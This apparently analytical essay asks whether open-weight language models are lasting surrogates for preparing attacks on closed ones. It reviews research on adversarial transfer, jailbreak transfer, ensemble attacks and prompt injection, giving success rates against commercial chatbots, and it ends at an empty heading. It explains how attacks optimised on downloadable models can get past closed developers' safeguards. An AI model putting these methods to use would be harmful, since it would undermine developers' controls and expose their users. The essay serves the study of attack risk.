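# Do converging representations make open-weight models permanent attack surrogates for closed ones?

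## Attacks prepared on one model and used on another: the argument in four premises

A transfer attack is an attack prepared on one machine-learning model and used on another. Researchers began studying these attacks in the 2010s, mostly on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. The research has since expanded to include large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text.

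Attackers have a practical reason to work this way, because many of the most capable language models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the developer's product or programming interface. Someone who wants to make a closed chatbot break its rules cannot inspect the model, and its owner may be monitoring every attempt. Working on an open-weight model is much easier, because anyone can download, inspect and modify its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. The attacker can run it on a private computer, try as many inputs as the hardware allows, and calculate how each small change to an input affects the output. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list among the risks of publishing weights that malicious users may discover flaws in an open-weight model that a similar closed model shares, and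 that the closed model's owner would have made harder to find directly through controls and monitoring. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes the same scenario with named models, in which an attacker optimises an input on GPT-oss, Llama or Gemma, all open-weight, and submits exactly that input to a larger proprietary model.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are coming to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. If this is right, and if attacks transfer between models because the models represent inputs similarly, open-weight models might remain useful for preparing attacks on closed ones indefinitely, and might become more useful over time.

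### Terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can lead a classifier to label a photograph of a cat as a toaster.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safety training taught it to refuse. If a developer trained a chatbot never to reveal how a film ends, any wording that got it to reveal the ending would be a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks are readable prose. Others contain an optimised suffix, a string of tokens (the word fragments that language models read) found by computer search and often meaningless to people.

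In a prompt injection, the victim is the user of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read during its task. For example, a traveller might ask an agent to summarise hotel reviews, one of which tells any AI reader to finish with a poem about otters. If the summary ends with the poem, the injection has worked. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards agency NIST, calls this "indirect" prompt injection and attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

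Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about a system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about its internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Many researchers use "white-box" more loosely to mean access to the weights. This looser sense suits open-weight models better, since their developers usually don't release the training data. A student who downloads a bird-identification model and can read its weights has white-box access in this sense, while one who uploads photographs to a website and gets back the word "robin" has black-box access.

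The source is the model on which someone prepares an attack, and the target is the model on which they then try it. Suppose the student alters a photograph of a robin until the downloaded model labels it a teapot, and then uploads it to the website. The downloaded model is the source, and the website's model is the target. The downloaded model is also a surrogate, because it stands in for a model the student cannot inspect. In the typical case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker has to train the surrogate, sometimes on answers collected from the target. With an open-weight language model, the attacker can skip most of that work.

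The transfer rate is the share of attacks prepared on a source that also succeed on a target, but studies differ in which attacks they count. Say the student prepares 100 altered photographs, of which 80 fool the downloaded model, and 40 of those 80 also fool the website. The transfer rate is 40% if all the photographs count, or 50% if only those that fooled the downloaded model do. Studies also differ in how many attempts they allow. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, keep only the jailbreaks that worked well on the source, collect ten answers to each from the target, and use the score of the most harmful one. By that measure, a jailbreak that succeeds fully once in ten tries counts as much as one that succeeds every time. This is reasonable if the concern is an attacker who will keep trying, but the resulting figure isn't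 comparable with one from a study that allowed a single try.

A model processes an input in successive stages called layers, and a representation is the list of numbers that encodes the input at one of them. A language model's lists for "the train is late" and "the train has been delayed" will usually be close together, with the list for "otters eat fish" further away. One model's lists may contain a thousand numbers and another's five thousand, so researchers cannot simply match them number by number. They can instead compare the patterns of which inputs are close together and which are far apart in each model. Representational similarity is the extent to which these patterns match over a large set of inputs.

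### The layers of a deployed chatbot

Developers build a public chatbot in stages, and an attack has to get past what each stage contributes. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, including dangerous knowledge. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and feedback on which answers people prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. The results of all this training are stored in the weights. The developer then adds external safeguards, such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs and teams or programs that monitor accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety announcement for a model then awaiting release, describes learned refusals, system-level classifiers and offline abuse detection, with tighter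 limits for accounts that the company considers higher risk. Some safeguards are close to the boundary between the weights and the external safeguards. For GPT-5.6, an earlier model, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's activations (the numbers that make up its representations) and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it.

Like a closed model, an open-weight surrogate has had pretraining and safety training, but it does not come with the closed developer's external safeguards, such as filters. An attack developed on the surrogate has therefore not been tested against those filters, and the attacker did not risk an account while developing it.

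### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for open-weight models as permanent surrogates runs as follows.

1. Convergence: the representations of capable models are becoming more alike.
2. Transfer: the more alike two models' representations are, the more attacks transfer between them.
3. Resemblance: open-weight models are like closed models in the respects that matter for transfer, and will remain so.
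4. Safeguards: the safeguards of closed developers do not cancel the effect.

Therefore open-weight models are lasting surrogates for closed ones, and transfer between them will grow.

The argument depends most on the transfer premise, and Angell and colleagues give the clearest reasoning for it. Nobody knows exactly what jailbreaks exploit, but suppose it is a flaw in how a model represents its input. Two models that represent the same text similarly would then tend to have the same flaw, and an input that exploits it in one should exploit it in the other. Angell and colleagues connect this directly to the convergence hypothesis.

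The premise also assumes that similarity on everyday text extends to the unusual text attackers often use. Researchers usually measure similarity on ordinary inputs. Angell and colleagues deliberately choose harmless instructions so that the models' refusals do not affect the score. But two models could be very similar on recipes and train timetables and still differ on a string of scrambled tokens. The assumption may well hold for some kinds of attack and fail for others.

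The conclusion also makes two separate claims, that transfer will grow and that open-weight models will be lasting surrogates. Transfer will grow only if convergence continues and safeguards do not improve faster than models converge. Open-weight models could be lasting surrogates without further convergence, provided that models are already similar enough and stay that way. Someone who doubts the convergence hypothesis therefore has reason to doubt that transfer will grow, but not yet to dismiss the worry about surrogates altogether.

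### Three senses of "permanent"

In the weakest sense, a surrogate is permanent by definition, because releasing weights lets anyone take and keep a copy, and nobody can recall them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model from their pages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as a significant barrier for casual users. But removal doesn't affect copies already stored or posted elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Similarly, when the developer of an open-weight model fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only those who install it, and an attacker can keep the old version.

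A stronger claim is that a released model stays useful against the closed models in service today. This is not true by definition. A closed developer can retrain a model, add a filter or withdraw the model, and the change applies to every user at once, while the surrogate stays the same. An open-weight model might therefore stop being useful as a surrogate within months, even if its weights circulate for decades.

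The most ambitious claim is that a model released today stays useful for attacking closed models that nobody has built yet. Convergence alone does not establish this. If capable models are all approaching one common way of representing the world, each can be pictured as a point at some distance from that endpoint. Two new models at distances *a* and *b* from the endpoint are at most *a* + *b* apart, so the gap between them closes as *a* and *b* shrink. But a model released in 2024 stays at a fixed distance *c*, so as future models approach the endpoint, their distance from the 2024 model tends towards *c* rather than zero. (This is only a picture, since the usual similarity scores are not true distances.) Whether *c* is small enough for attacks to transfer is an open question.

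Convergence better supports a claim about open-weight models as a class than one about any single model. Individual models might become outdated, and newer releases might replace them as surrogates. But then permanence depends on developers continuing to publish capable models, so the resemblance premise has to cover the future as well as the present.

### What would count against each premise

The convergence premise would be in doubt if similarity stayed level or fell over several generations of independently trained models as they became more capable. A rise would need careful interpretation, because models that share an ancestor or much of their training data may look alike for that reason alone. The choice of measure also matters. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes disagreements among recent studies to their different criteria of similarity. If similarity rose on one measure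 but not on another, a defender of the premise would have to explain which kind of similarity attacks depend on.

The strongest evidence against the transfer premise would be pairs of very similar models between which attacks rarely transfer. Frequent transfer between dissimilar models would also be a problem, because it would suggest that something other than similarity causes transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) formulates one such alternative in order to test it. Under this hypothesis, attacks on one model will fool another whenever both perform a task well and are easy to fool, regardless of how they represent anything. A correlation between similarity and transfer would not show that one causes the other, since models from the same developer may share both their representations and their weaknesses for some third reason. An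 experiment that makes models more similar is more informative. Angell and colleagues do this through distillation, training one model to imitate another using only the other's answers to harmless requests. If such training made two models more alike and transfer did not rise, the premise would lose much of its support. If transfer did rise, the cause could still be something else that distillation changed.

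The resemblance premise could fail for commercial or political reasons, for instance if developers stopped publishing their most capable models or governments forbade it. It could also fail for technical reasons, if closed developers adopted training data, designs or safety methods with no open-weight counterpart. A high transfer rate from one open-weight model to another, alongside a low or falling rate from open-weight models to closed ones, would suggest that the premise was failing. Researchers can compare representations directly only when they can see inside both models, and all 20 models that Angell and colleagues compare are open-weight. Applying their findings to a closed model therefore already relies on the resemblance premise.

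Testing the safeguards premise requires running the same transferred attacks against a closed model with and without its external safeguards. If, over successive models, the attacks did better and better against the bare model but no better, or worse, against the complete system, the safeguards would be cancelling the effect. Only the developer can normally make this comparison, because outsiders cannot switch the safeguards off. The safeguards could cancel the effect even if some attacks still succeeded, as long as practice on a surrogate gave attackers no better odds than working on the closed system directly. Angell and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse cannot repair flaws in its representations, and they recommend external classifiers, which a developer can audit and upgrade separately from the model. But such a classifier is usually a neural network too, so if the transfer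 premise is correct, attackers may be able to find surrogates for it as well.

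## Why adversarial images transfer between classifiers

Researchers noticed that adversarial examples transfer between models soon after they discovered adversarial examples, and they still disagree about why. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) collects the proposed explanations. Several attribute transfer to similarities in what different models learn, whether in their weights, the features they rely on, or the boundaries they draw between classes. Similar weights now look like the weakest explanation. The survey cites a finding that models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, do not have similar weights, and suggests that such similarity may occur only with smaller and simpler datasets.

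### Aligned gradients

A classifier's loss measures how wrong its answer to an image is. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. Together, these rates define the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss most. A simple attack calculates this direction on the source and moves the image a short way along it. How much this raises the target's loss depends on the target's own gradient.

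Call the source's gradient *s* and the target's gradient *t*, both taken at the same image, and write |*s*| and |*t*| for their lengths. A step of size *e* along the source's gradient changes the image by *e* × *s*/|*s*|. For a small step, the rise in the target's loss is roughly the dot product of this change with *t* (multiply the matching entries and add up the results), which comes to *e* × (*s* · *t*)/|*s*|. The dot product of two arrows equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between them, so |*s*| cancels and leaves:

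rise in the target's loss ≈ *e* × |*t*| × cos θ

Suppose the target's gradient has length 4, and the loss has to rise by 0.8 before the target changes its answer. An attacker who could see the target's gradient would have a cosine of 1 and need a step of 0.2. If the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees), the step has to be 0.4. If it is 0.1 (about 84 degrees), the step has to be 2. If people start to notice the change at a step size of 0.5, the attack with a step of 0.4 transfers unnoticed, but the one with a step of 2 does not.

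Even a cosine of 0.1 is far better than chance. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers. Two random directions in that many dimensions have an average cosine of about 0.014, ignoring the sign. An attack from a source whose gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's therefore does about seven times as much damage as typical random noise of the same size.

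*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies the same two factors, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the source's. It adds a third factor, how much the source's loss varies with its training data. A complex classifier can have a bumpy loss surface, and many of the bumps come from its particular training examples. An attack that climbs one of these bumps may fail even against a classifier of the same type trained on different data. Simpler models tend to have smoother surfaces, and Demontis and colleagues found they usually make better surrogates. Their experiments covered handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, with classifiers ranging from logistic regression to neural networks.

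*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that attacks tended to transfer better when the target's gradient was larger, regardless of which method had produced them. The study concerned commercial image-recognition services, whose gradients outsiders cannot measure, so this result comes from local models that the researchers built to stand in for them.

The length of the target's gradient does not depend on the source model. Some targets are easy to fool, and attacks from many sources will work on them. A high transfer rate may therefore reflect an easily fooled target more than similarity between the two models.

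The cosine also differs from representational similarity, which researchers usually measure on ordinary inputs. The gradient describes the effect of changing an image slightly in any direction, including directions in which real photographs never vary. So similar representations make aligned gradients plausible but don't guarantee them.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

The gradient is only the most damaging direction, and others may also work. Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many there are by looking for mutually perpendicular ones. Suppose a change must have at least a fraction *a* of the gradient's effect to fool the model. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/*a*² of them can qualify. That is at most four directions if *a* is 0.5 and a hundred if *a* is 0.1. Fragile models, for which *a*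 is small, can therefore have many independent weak directions, which makes two of them more likely to have some in common.

Tramèr and colleagues first tested this on two simple, fully connected networks trained to read the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. On average, they found about 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the source, of which about 25 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. This suggests that the two models share a large continuous region of adversarial images rather than a few scattered points.

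The result was much weaker for a pair of convolutional networks, a design better suited to images. The source network had about 15 such directions, and only about two transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. The figure of 25 shared dimensions, which Zhang and colleagues also quote in their survey, comes from one pair of simple networks on an easy task, so it doesn't establish a general property of classifiers.

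Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far images lie from a model's decision boundary, the surface at which its answer changes. They compared a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network by moving each image towards the nearest image of another class, in an adversarial direction and in a random direction. For most pairs of models, the distance between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either one. An attack that goes a little way past the source model's boundary will therefore usually cross the target model's as well.

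The same measurements help explain why an early form of adversarial training did little to stop transfer. In this defence, developers train a model on adversarial images with their correct labels. When the source was an undefended neural network, its boundary was on average 1.64 units from the image. The gap between the source's and target's boundaries was 0.32 units when the target was also undefended and 0.63 when it had received adversarial training. The defence roughly doubled the gap, but an attack still had to move an image only about 2.3 units to cross both boundaries, and the attacks in the experiment moved images by 5.

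An attack that barely crosses the source's boundary has no such margin. Tramèr and colleagues tried a method that can find smaller changes than the standard gradient step. On images that both models had originally classified correctly, it fooled the source 93% of the time, but only 17% of those successes transferred, compared with 95% for the gradient step. How well an attack works on its source is therefore a poor guide to how well it will transfer.

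### When accurate, fragile models do not share attacks

Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler task, telling 3s from 7s, to examine the hypothesis that attacks transfer whenever two models are accurate and easy to fool. They first shifted each digit towards the other class along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, a change that doesn't depend on any model. Some images showed a faint "ghost" of the other digit, but people could still read them easily. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from nearly 100% to 76%. For linear and quadratic models on this task, they proved that any two accurate models must share this weakness, so the data alone guarantee some transfer between them.

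They then altered the data so that the guarantee failed. In every image they changed two pixels near the centre, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and matching signs in the 7s. Neither pixel alone carries any information about the digit, so a linear model, which only adds up separate contributions from each pixel, gives them no weight. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly.

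Before the alteration, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the linear and the quadratic model. Afterwards, both models were still accurate and easy to fool, but an attack on one no longer worked on the other. An attacker had to combine the changes that fooled each one to fool both. This result refutes the hypothesis as a general rule and fits the transfer premise well, since transfer disappeared when the models began to rely on different information. But the dataset was artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset behaves this way.

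### Features or bugs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that separately trained models share weak directions because of their training data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. For a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average. It is robustly useful if the correlation holds even after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make to each image. Ordinary training rewards a classifier equally for using useful features whether or not they are robust, so it might learn to recognise cats by a faint texture that no person would notice as well as by their ears.

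The best evidence for this view comes from a dataset that looks mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that people would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled pictures. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data. The imperceptible changes must therefore have contained real information about what cats look like to a classifier.

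In a stricter version, every class had a fixed wrong label. All dogs, for example, were labeled as cats. The visible features then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, so a classifier that learned from them would do badly on normal pictures. The new classifier still got 43.7% of normal pictures right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments and got 62.0% in the first and 33.4% in the stricter one.

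This account explains transfer without assuming that the models have much else in common. The fragile features are in the data, so separately trained models tend to learn the same ones, and manipulating one of these features fools every model that uses it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the strict version of the mislabelled data, which they had built using a sixth model. That model's attacks transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from the data.

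*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed how to deliberately produce adversarial examples that do not fit this description. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one classifier but not ten similar ones. The resulting images fooled their source classifier 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% made a newly trained classifier give the intended wrong label, compared with 52.1% of images made by the standard method. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with the non-transferring images, the new classifier scored 2.5% on normal pictures, which is below chance. It had learned to match the visible features to the wrong labels, because the hidden changes contained nothing it could learn.

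Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features in the data. A classifier had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule can solve this task and withstand large changes in brightness. A network trained until it had memorised almost every label, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on nearly every test image when the image was changed very slightly. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

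In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues wrote that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to features. They also argued that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between features and transfer, since the examples from which a new model learns nothing are the ones that don't transfer. The two sides largely agree on this. Nakkiran's more serious objection is about how features are defined. For every robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that agrees with it on all the real data, so whether a dataset "contains" fragile features depends partly on which kinds of classifier are being considered. This leaves room for new architectures to learn different features from the same data.

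Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is by showing each adversarial image to four copies of the attacked model that differed only in their random starting points. If the copies' answers hardly changed, they counted the image as a bug of the attacked model. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 3 of its 255 steps, about 40% of the successful images were bugs by the loosest of their three thresholds. At 8 steps, only 0.2% were. Small changes to the image also tended to undo bugs. When the researchers applied the crops, flips and rotations used in training to images designed not to transfer, the attacked model returned to the right answer 86% of the time. Under the same changes, images from a standard attack kept their false label about 95% of the time.

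By this estimate, an attacker who can make somewhat larger changes will mostly exploit shared features without trying to. An attacker can do this more deliberately by attacking several surrogates at once. However, the method defines bugs by their failure to transfer between copies of one architecture, so it cannot measure how often feature-based attacks transfer between very different models.

The features account also suggests that shared training data could both make models' representations similar and help attacks transfer between them. If so, transfer would depend on how much training data the models share, and might not rise just because models become more capable.

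### Does measured similarity predict transfer?

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) tested the connection on 20 convolutional networks. They measured representational similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similar a layer of one model is to a layer of another, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (matching). They compared these scores with the success rates of 14 kinds of transferred attack.

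The correlations were neither strong nor consistent. AlexNet, an early and fairly simple network, and the VGG and DenseNet families showed signs of a relationship, but the ResNet and RegNet families showed none. No attack showed a consistent correlation across all the models. A second score, which compared only layers at similar depths, gave no clearer result. SqueezeNet and MNASNet, the most similar pair, had one of the lowest transfer rates for the attacks that Klause and Bunzel examined most closely.

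A similar pair with little transfer contradicts what the transfer premise predicts. But the study could easily have missed a real relationship between similarity and transfer. The similarity scores for whole networks ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, and most of the attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate everywhere. Correlations are hard to detect when neither quantity varies much. Ten of the 14 attacks also had success rates of 89% to 94% after transfer, higher than the 87% that attacks averaged on the networks they were made for. One would normally expect an attack to do best on its own source, so it's unclear how far these rates measure transfer in the usual sense.

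Klause and Bunzel's one apparent success was a decision tree, a program that predicts by following a series of yes-or-no questions. For two groups of attacks, it estimated transfer rates to within one percentage point in more than 70% of cases, but for attacks that used full knowledge of the source, it did so in only about 3%. The tree's inputs also included each network's number of layers, which nearly identifies the network. The tree may therefore have learned each network's usual transfer rate instead of a link between similarity and transfer, and Klause and Bunzel could not find a pattern that explained its accuracy.

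Their most useful result may be an asymmetry between sources and targets. AlexNet was the best source for eight of the 14 attacks and the hardest target for eight. The largest RegNet was the easiest target for all 14 and the worst source for eight. Similarity cannot explain this, because the similarity between two models is the same in both directions. The gradient account can, because it includes the target's fragility and the smoothness of the source's loss. Any study that relates similarity to transfer therefore needs to account for how weak each target is and how good each source is.

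### Robust models as sources

Adversarial training is the standard defence for image classifiers, and it affects how well attacks transfer from a model as well as to it. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures and obtained ordinary versions of the same designs. Testing every pair was impractical, so they measured transfer from eight sources to 16 targets on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Half of each group was adversarially trained. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the attacked images, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

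| Source | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarial training worked fairly well as a defence against attacks from ordinary models. The larger adversarially trained models scored between about 59% and 69% without any attack, and attacks from ordinary models caused a moderate fall, to 48%. Attacks from other adversarially trained models reduced their scores to 13%. Adversarially trained models were also better sources of attacks between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which have quite different designs.

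Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches models to rely on meaningful parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, instead of fine texture. In their account, different robust models rely on the same parts, so an attack on those parts fools them all. The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive but thin, since it consists of a visual comparison of which pixels influenced a few models.

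*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measured more directly whether two classifiers are sensitive to changes in the same regions of an image. The similarity was close to zero when one or both classifiers were ordinary, but consistently positive when both were robust, even across architectures. Attacks also transferred better between robust classifiers, where a plain attack did about as well as one designed to transfer.

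This is some of the best support for the transfer premise in vision, because one change in training raised both similarity and transfer. But the relevant similarity was in what the models are sensitive to, which ordinary representational scores may not capture. A rival explanation is that an attack has to change the image in ways that matter more to fool a robust source, and such changes might fool almost any classifier. Awad and colleagues' results give this explanation some support, since attacks from robust sources transferred better than attacks from ordinary ones, even to ordinary targets. However, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found only weak transfer to ordinary targets. The two studies used different attacks and measures, so the disagreement doesn't settle which explanation is right.

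### What could carry over to text and refusal

The gradient formula does not apply directly to text. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter, but no token lies halfway between "otter" and "train". A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and anyone with the weights can calculate a gradient for those numbers. But a closed chatbot accepts only whole tokens, and swapping one for another changes the numbers by a large amount, so a straight-line approximation may be poor. The counts of perpendicular directions and the distances to boundaries also depend on continuous inputs. They remain relevant to chatbots that accept images, since an attacker can adjust the pixels.

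The asymmetry between sources and targets should carry over to chatbots, because it doesn't depend on the inputs being images. Some chatbots will be easier to jailbreak than others, whichever model the attack was developed on. A correlation between model similarity and jailbreak transfer would therefore mean little unless the researchers had controlled for these differences.

Of the three accounts, the one based on fragile features is probably the easiest to apply to chatbots. The definition from Ilyas and colleagues only needs small changes to pixels replaced with rewordings that leave the request the same. The chatbot that must never reveal how a film ends might learn to refuse mainly when a request contains the word "ending", if most of its training examples contained that word. It would then answer someone who asked about "the last ten minutes". Another developer's chatbot would have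 the same gap if its training examples had the same bias.

But the vision experiments mostly compared models trained for the same task on the same images. Chatbot developers pretrain on overlapping text, while the examples they use to teach refusal differ between companies and are often unpublished. Fragile features from pretraining may therefore be widely shared, and those from safety training less so. The two altered pixels in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment stopped transfer even between models trained on identical data.

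The limit on size also largely disappears for jailbreaks, which do not have to be imperceptible and may run to several paragraphs. Crawford and colleagues found that bugs are common among very small changes and rare among larger ones, so this freedom should leave more room to exploit weaknesses that models share. But a computer search for a suffix that works on one surrogate could easily find something peculiar to that surrogate, much like Nakkiran's bugs. Transfer also depends on where the attacker intervenes. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* found that even between image classifiers, attacks on the pixels can transfer while attacks made directly on a model's internal activations seemingly do not.

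Jailbreaks also have to achieve more than most attacks on classifiers. Many vision studies count any wrong label as a success, but a jailbreak has to make the model stop refusing and give a useful answer. This is closer to forcing one particular wrong label, which is what Nakkiran's figures measure.

It is less clear whether the result about robust sources also holds for language models. Developers train chatbots to resist known jailbreaks. If this training made different chatbots sensitive to the same things, it would make open-weight models more useful as surrogates, and the best-defended ones would be the most useful. But training a chatbot to refuse may change how it responds to a request without much changing how it represents the request, in which case the result for image classifiers would not carry over.

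## Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker who can download one public model can usually download ten, and can look for an input that fools all of them. Researchers call such a set of surrogates an ensemble. An image that fools one classifier may exploit a quirk of that classifier, as Nakkiran's bugs did, but an image that fools ten probably exploits something they have in common that an eleventh may well share. Similarly, a rule that fits three thousand observations is more likely to capture a real pattern than one that fits three.

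Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) proposed attacking several models at once in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They used five ImageNet classifiers and 100 photographs, and chose a particular wrong label for each photograph. When they prepared the images on one classifier, another classifier gave the chosen label for only 0% to 4% of them. When they prepared the images on four classifiers, the fifth gave the chosen label for 11% to 46%. The images prepared on four classifiers were altered somewhat more, but larger alterations had not helped the attacks prepared on one. They also tried the images on Clarifai, a commercial service whose design and training data they did not know. They judged that it gave a label close to the chosen one for 18% of the images prepared on several classifiers, compared with 2% of those prepared on one.

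### What the attacker minimises

Suppose the attacker has *T* surrogates and wants them all to give an altered image *x* the wrong label *y*. For each surrogate, the loss *L* measures how far its answer is from *y*. The standard objective is to find the *x* that minimises the average:

(1/*T*) × [*L*₁(*x*, *y*) + *L*₂(*x*, *y*) + … + *L*_T(*x*, *y*)]

The attacker must do this without changing any pixel by more than a set limit.

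Liu and colleagues (2016) averaged the surrogates' predicted probabilities instead. Dong and colleagues later introduced the version that averages losses, according to the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026). The difference matters when an image fools one surrogate but not another. Suppose two surrogates give the attacker's target label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. The average probability is about 0.45, and the loss, which is its negative logarithm, is only 0.8. The separate losses are 0.1 and 6.9, which average 3.5, so the attacker still has a strong reason to work on the second surrogate. This helps explain why some of the 2016 images failed even on classifiers in the ensemble that produced them.

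The averaged loss only estimates the loss on models outside the ensemble, which is what matters to the attacker. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a generalisation problem, with surrogates in place of training data. It defines an image's transferability error as the gap between its expected loss over a population of models and that of the best possible attack image. Here the attacker wants a high loss on the correct label. The paper proves an upper limit on this error that tightens as the number of surrogates grows and loosens as they become more dependent on one another. In experiments with 54 small classifiers, attacks on more models at once, up to 18, succeeded more often against a separate, larger network.

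The theorem's basic form assumes that the target comes from the same population as the surrogates. For a closed model, that is close to assuming the resemblance premise.

### How much each extra surrogate adds

A different team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how transfer grows with the size of the ensemble. They collected 64 public image classifiers and drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. They then tried the resulting images on seven other classifiers. The attacks started from 100 photographs, and each aimed at one of five labels: cat, car, ship, deer or bird. The success rate approximately followed a logarithmic formula:

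success rate = α × log *T* + *C*

Here *C* depends on the target label and other conditions, while the slope α depends on the target model's architecture. Each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 8 points, going from one surrogate to two takes one extra model, but gaining another 8 points by going from 32 to 64 takes 32 more. The formula must eventually fail, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

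The number of surrogates overstates how much independent information an attacker has. Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that the gap between the attacker's result and the best achievable loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of surrogates, if the surrogates are independent random draws. They acknowledge that theirs were not independent, since all were trained on ImageNet. Eight of the 64 were RegNets and seven were VGGs. They also found that simple averaging worked poorly with large ensembles, because the models' gradients conflicted and largely cancelled out. The logarithmic trend appeared only with search methods that reduce this conflict.

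As the ensembles grew, the changes to the images looked more like the target object. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that transferable attacks exploit features in the data, because a large ensemble should filter out changes that matter to only one model.

The trend also held against defences. Liu and colleagues (2024) tested two adversarially trained classifiers and four systems that try to clean an image before classifying it. A large ensemble raised the success rate by more than 20% against the adversarially trained models, and by more than 30% against DiffPure, which uses an image generator to remove alterations. All the surrogates were public models rather than copies of the defended systems.

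Chatbots that accept images were harder targets at first. Images prepared on small ensembles of the 64 classifiers rarely worked on three open-weight multimodal models, though success rose as the ensemble grew. The researchers then switched to 12 public CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, and tried the images on six commercial chatbots and three open-weight ones. The paper's best-known result, a success rate above 90% against GPT-4o, comes from tests that allowed the larger of two limits on how much the image could change and counted any description mentioning the target object as a success. Even then, the rate ranged from 52% for cars to 99% for cats, and averaged 86% over the five labels. With half the permitted change, the average was 47%. A stricter measure, which also rejected images that the chatbot described as noisy or modified, gave rates above 30% for most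 labels at the smaller limit.

Newer models are also vulnerable. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a new attack on six frontier multimodal models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. They counted an attack as successful if the model's description of the altered image was close enough to its description of a different image the attacker had chosen. The average success rate was 60.0% with one surrogate, 70.3% or 74.9% with two, depending on the pair, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. The fourth surrogate may have added so little because it had the same architecture as one of the first three.

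Ensembles have helped less with jailbreaks. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found that image jailbreaks prepared on eight models at once failed on models outside the ensemble, unless the models were highly similar. Some attacks made directly on a model's internal activations also still fail to transfer when prepared on an ensemble.

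### Convergence and the gain from an ensemble

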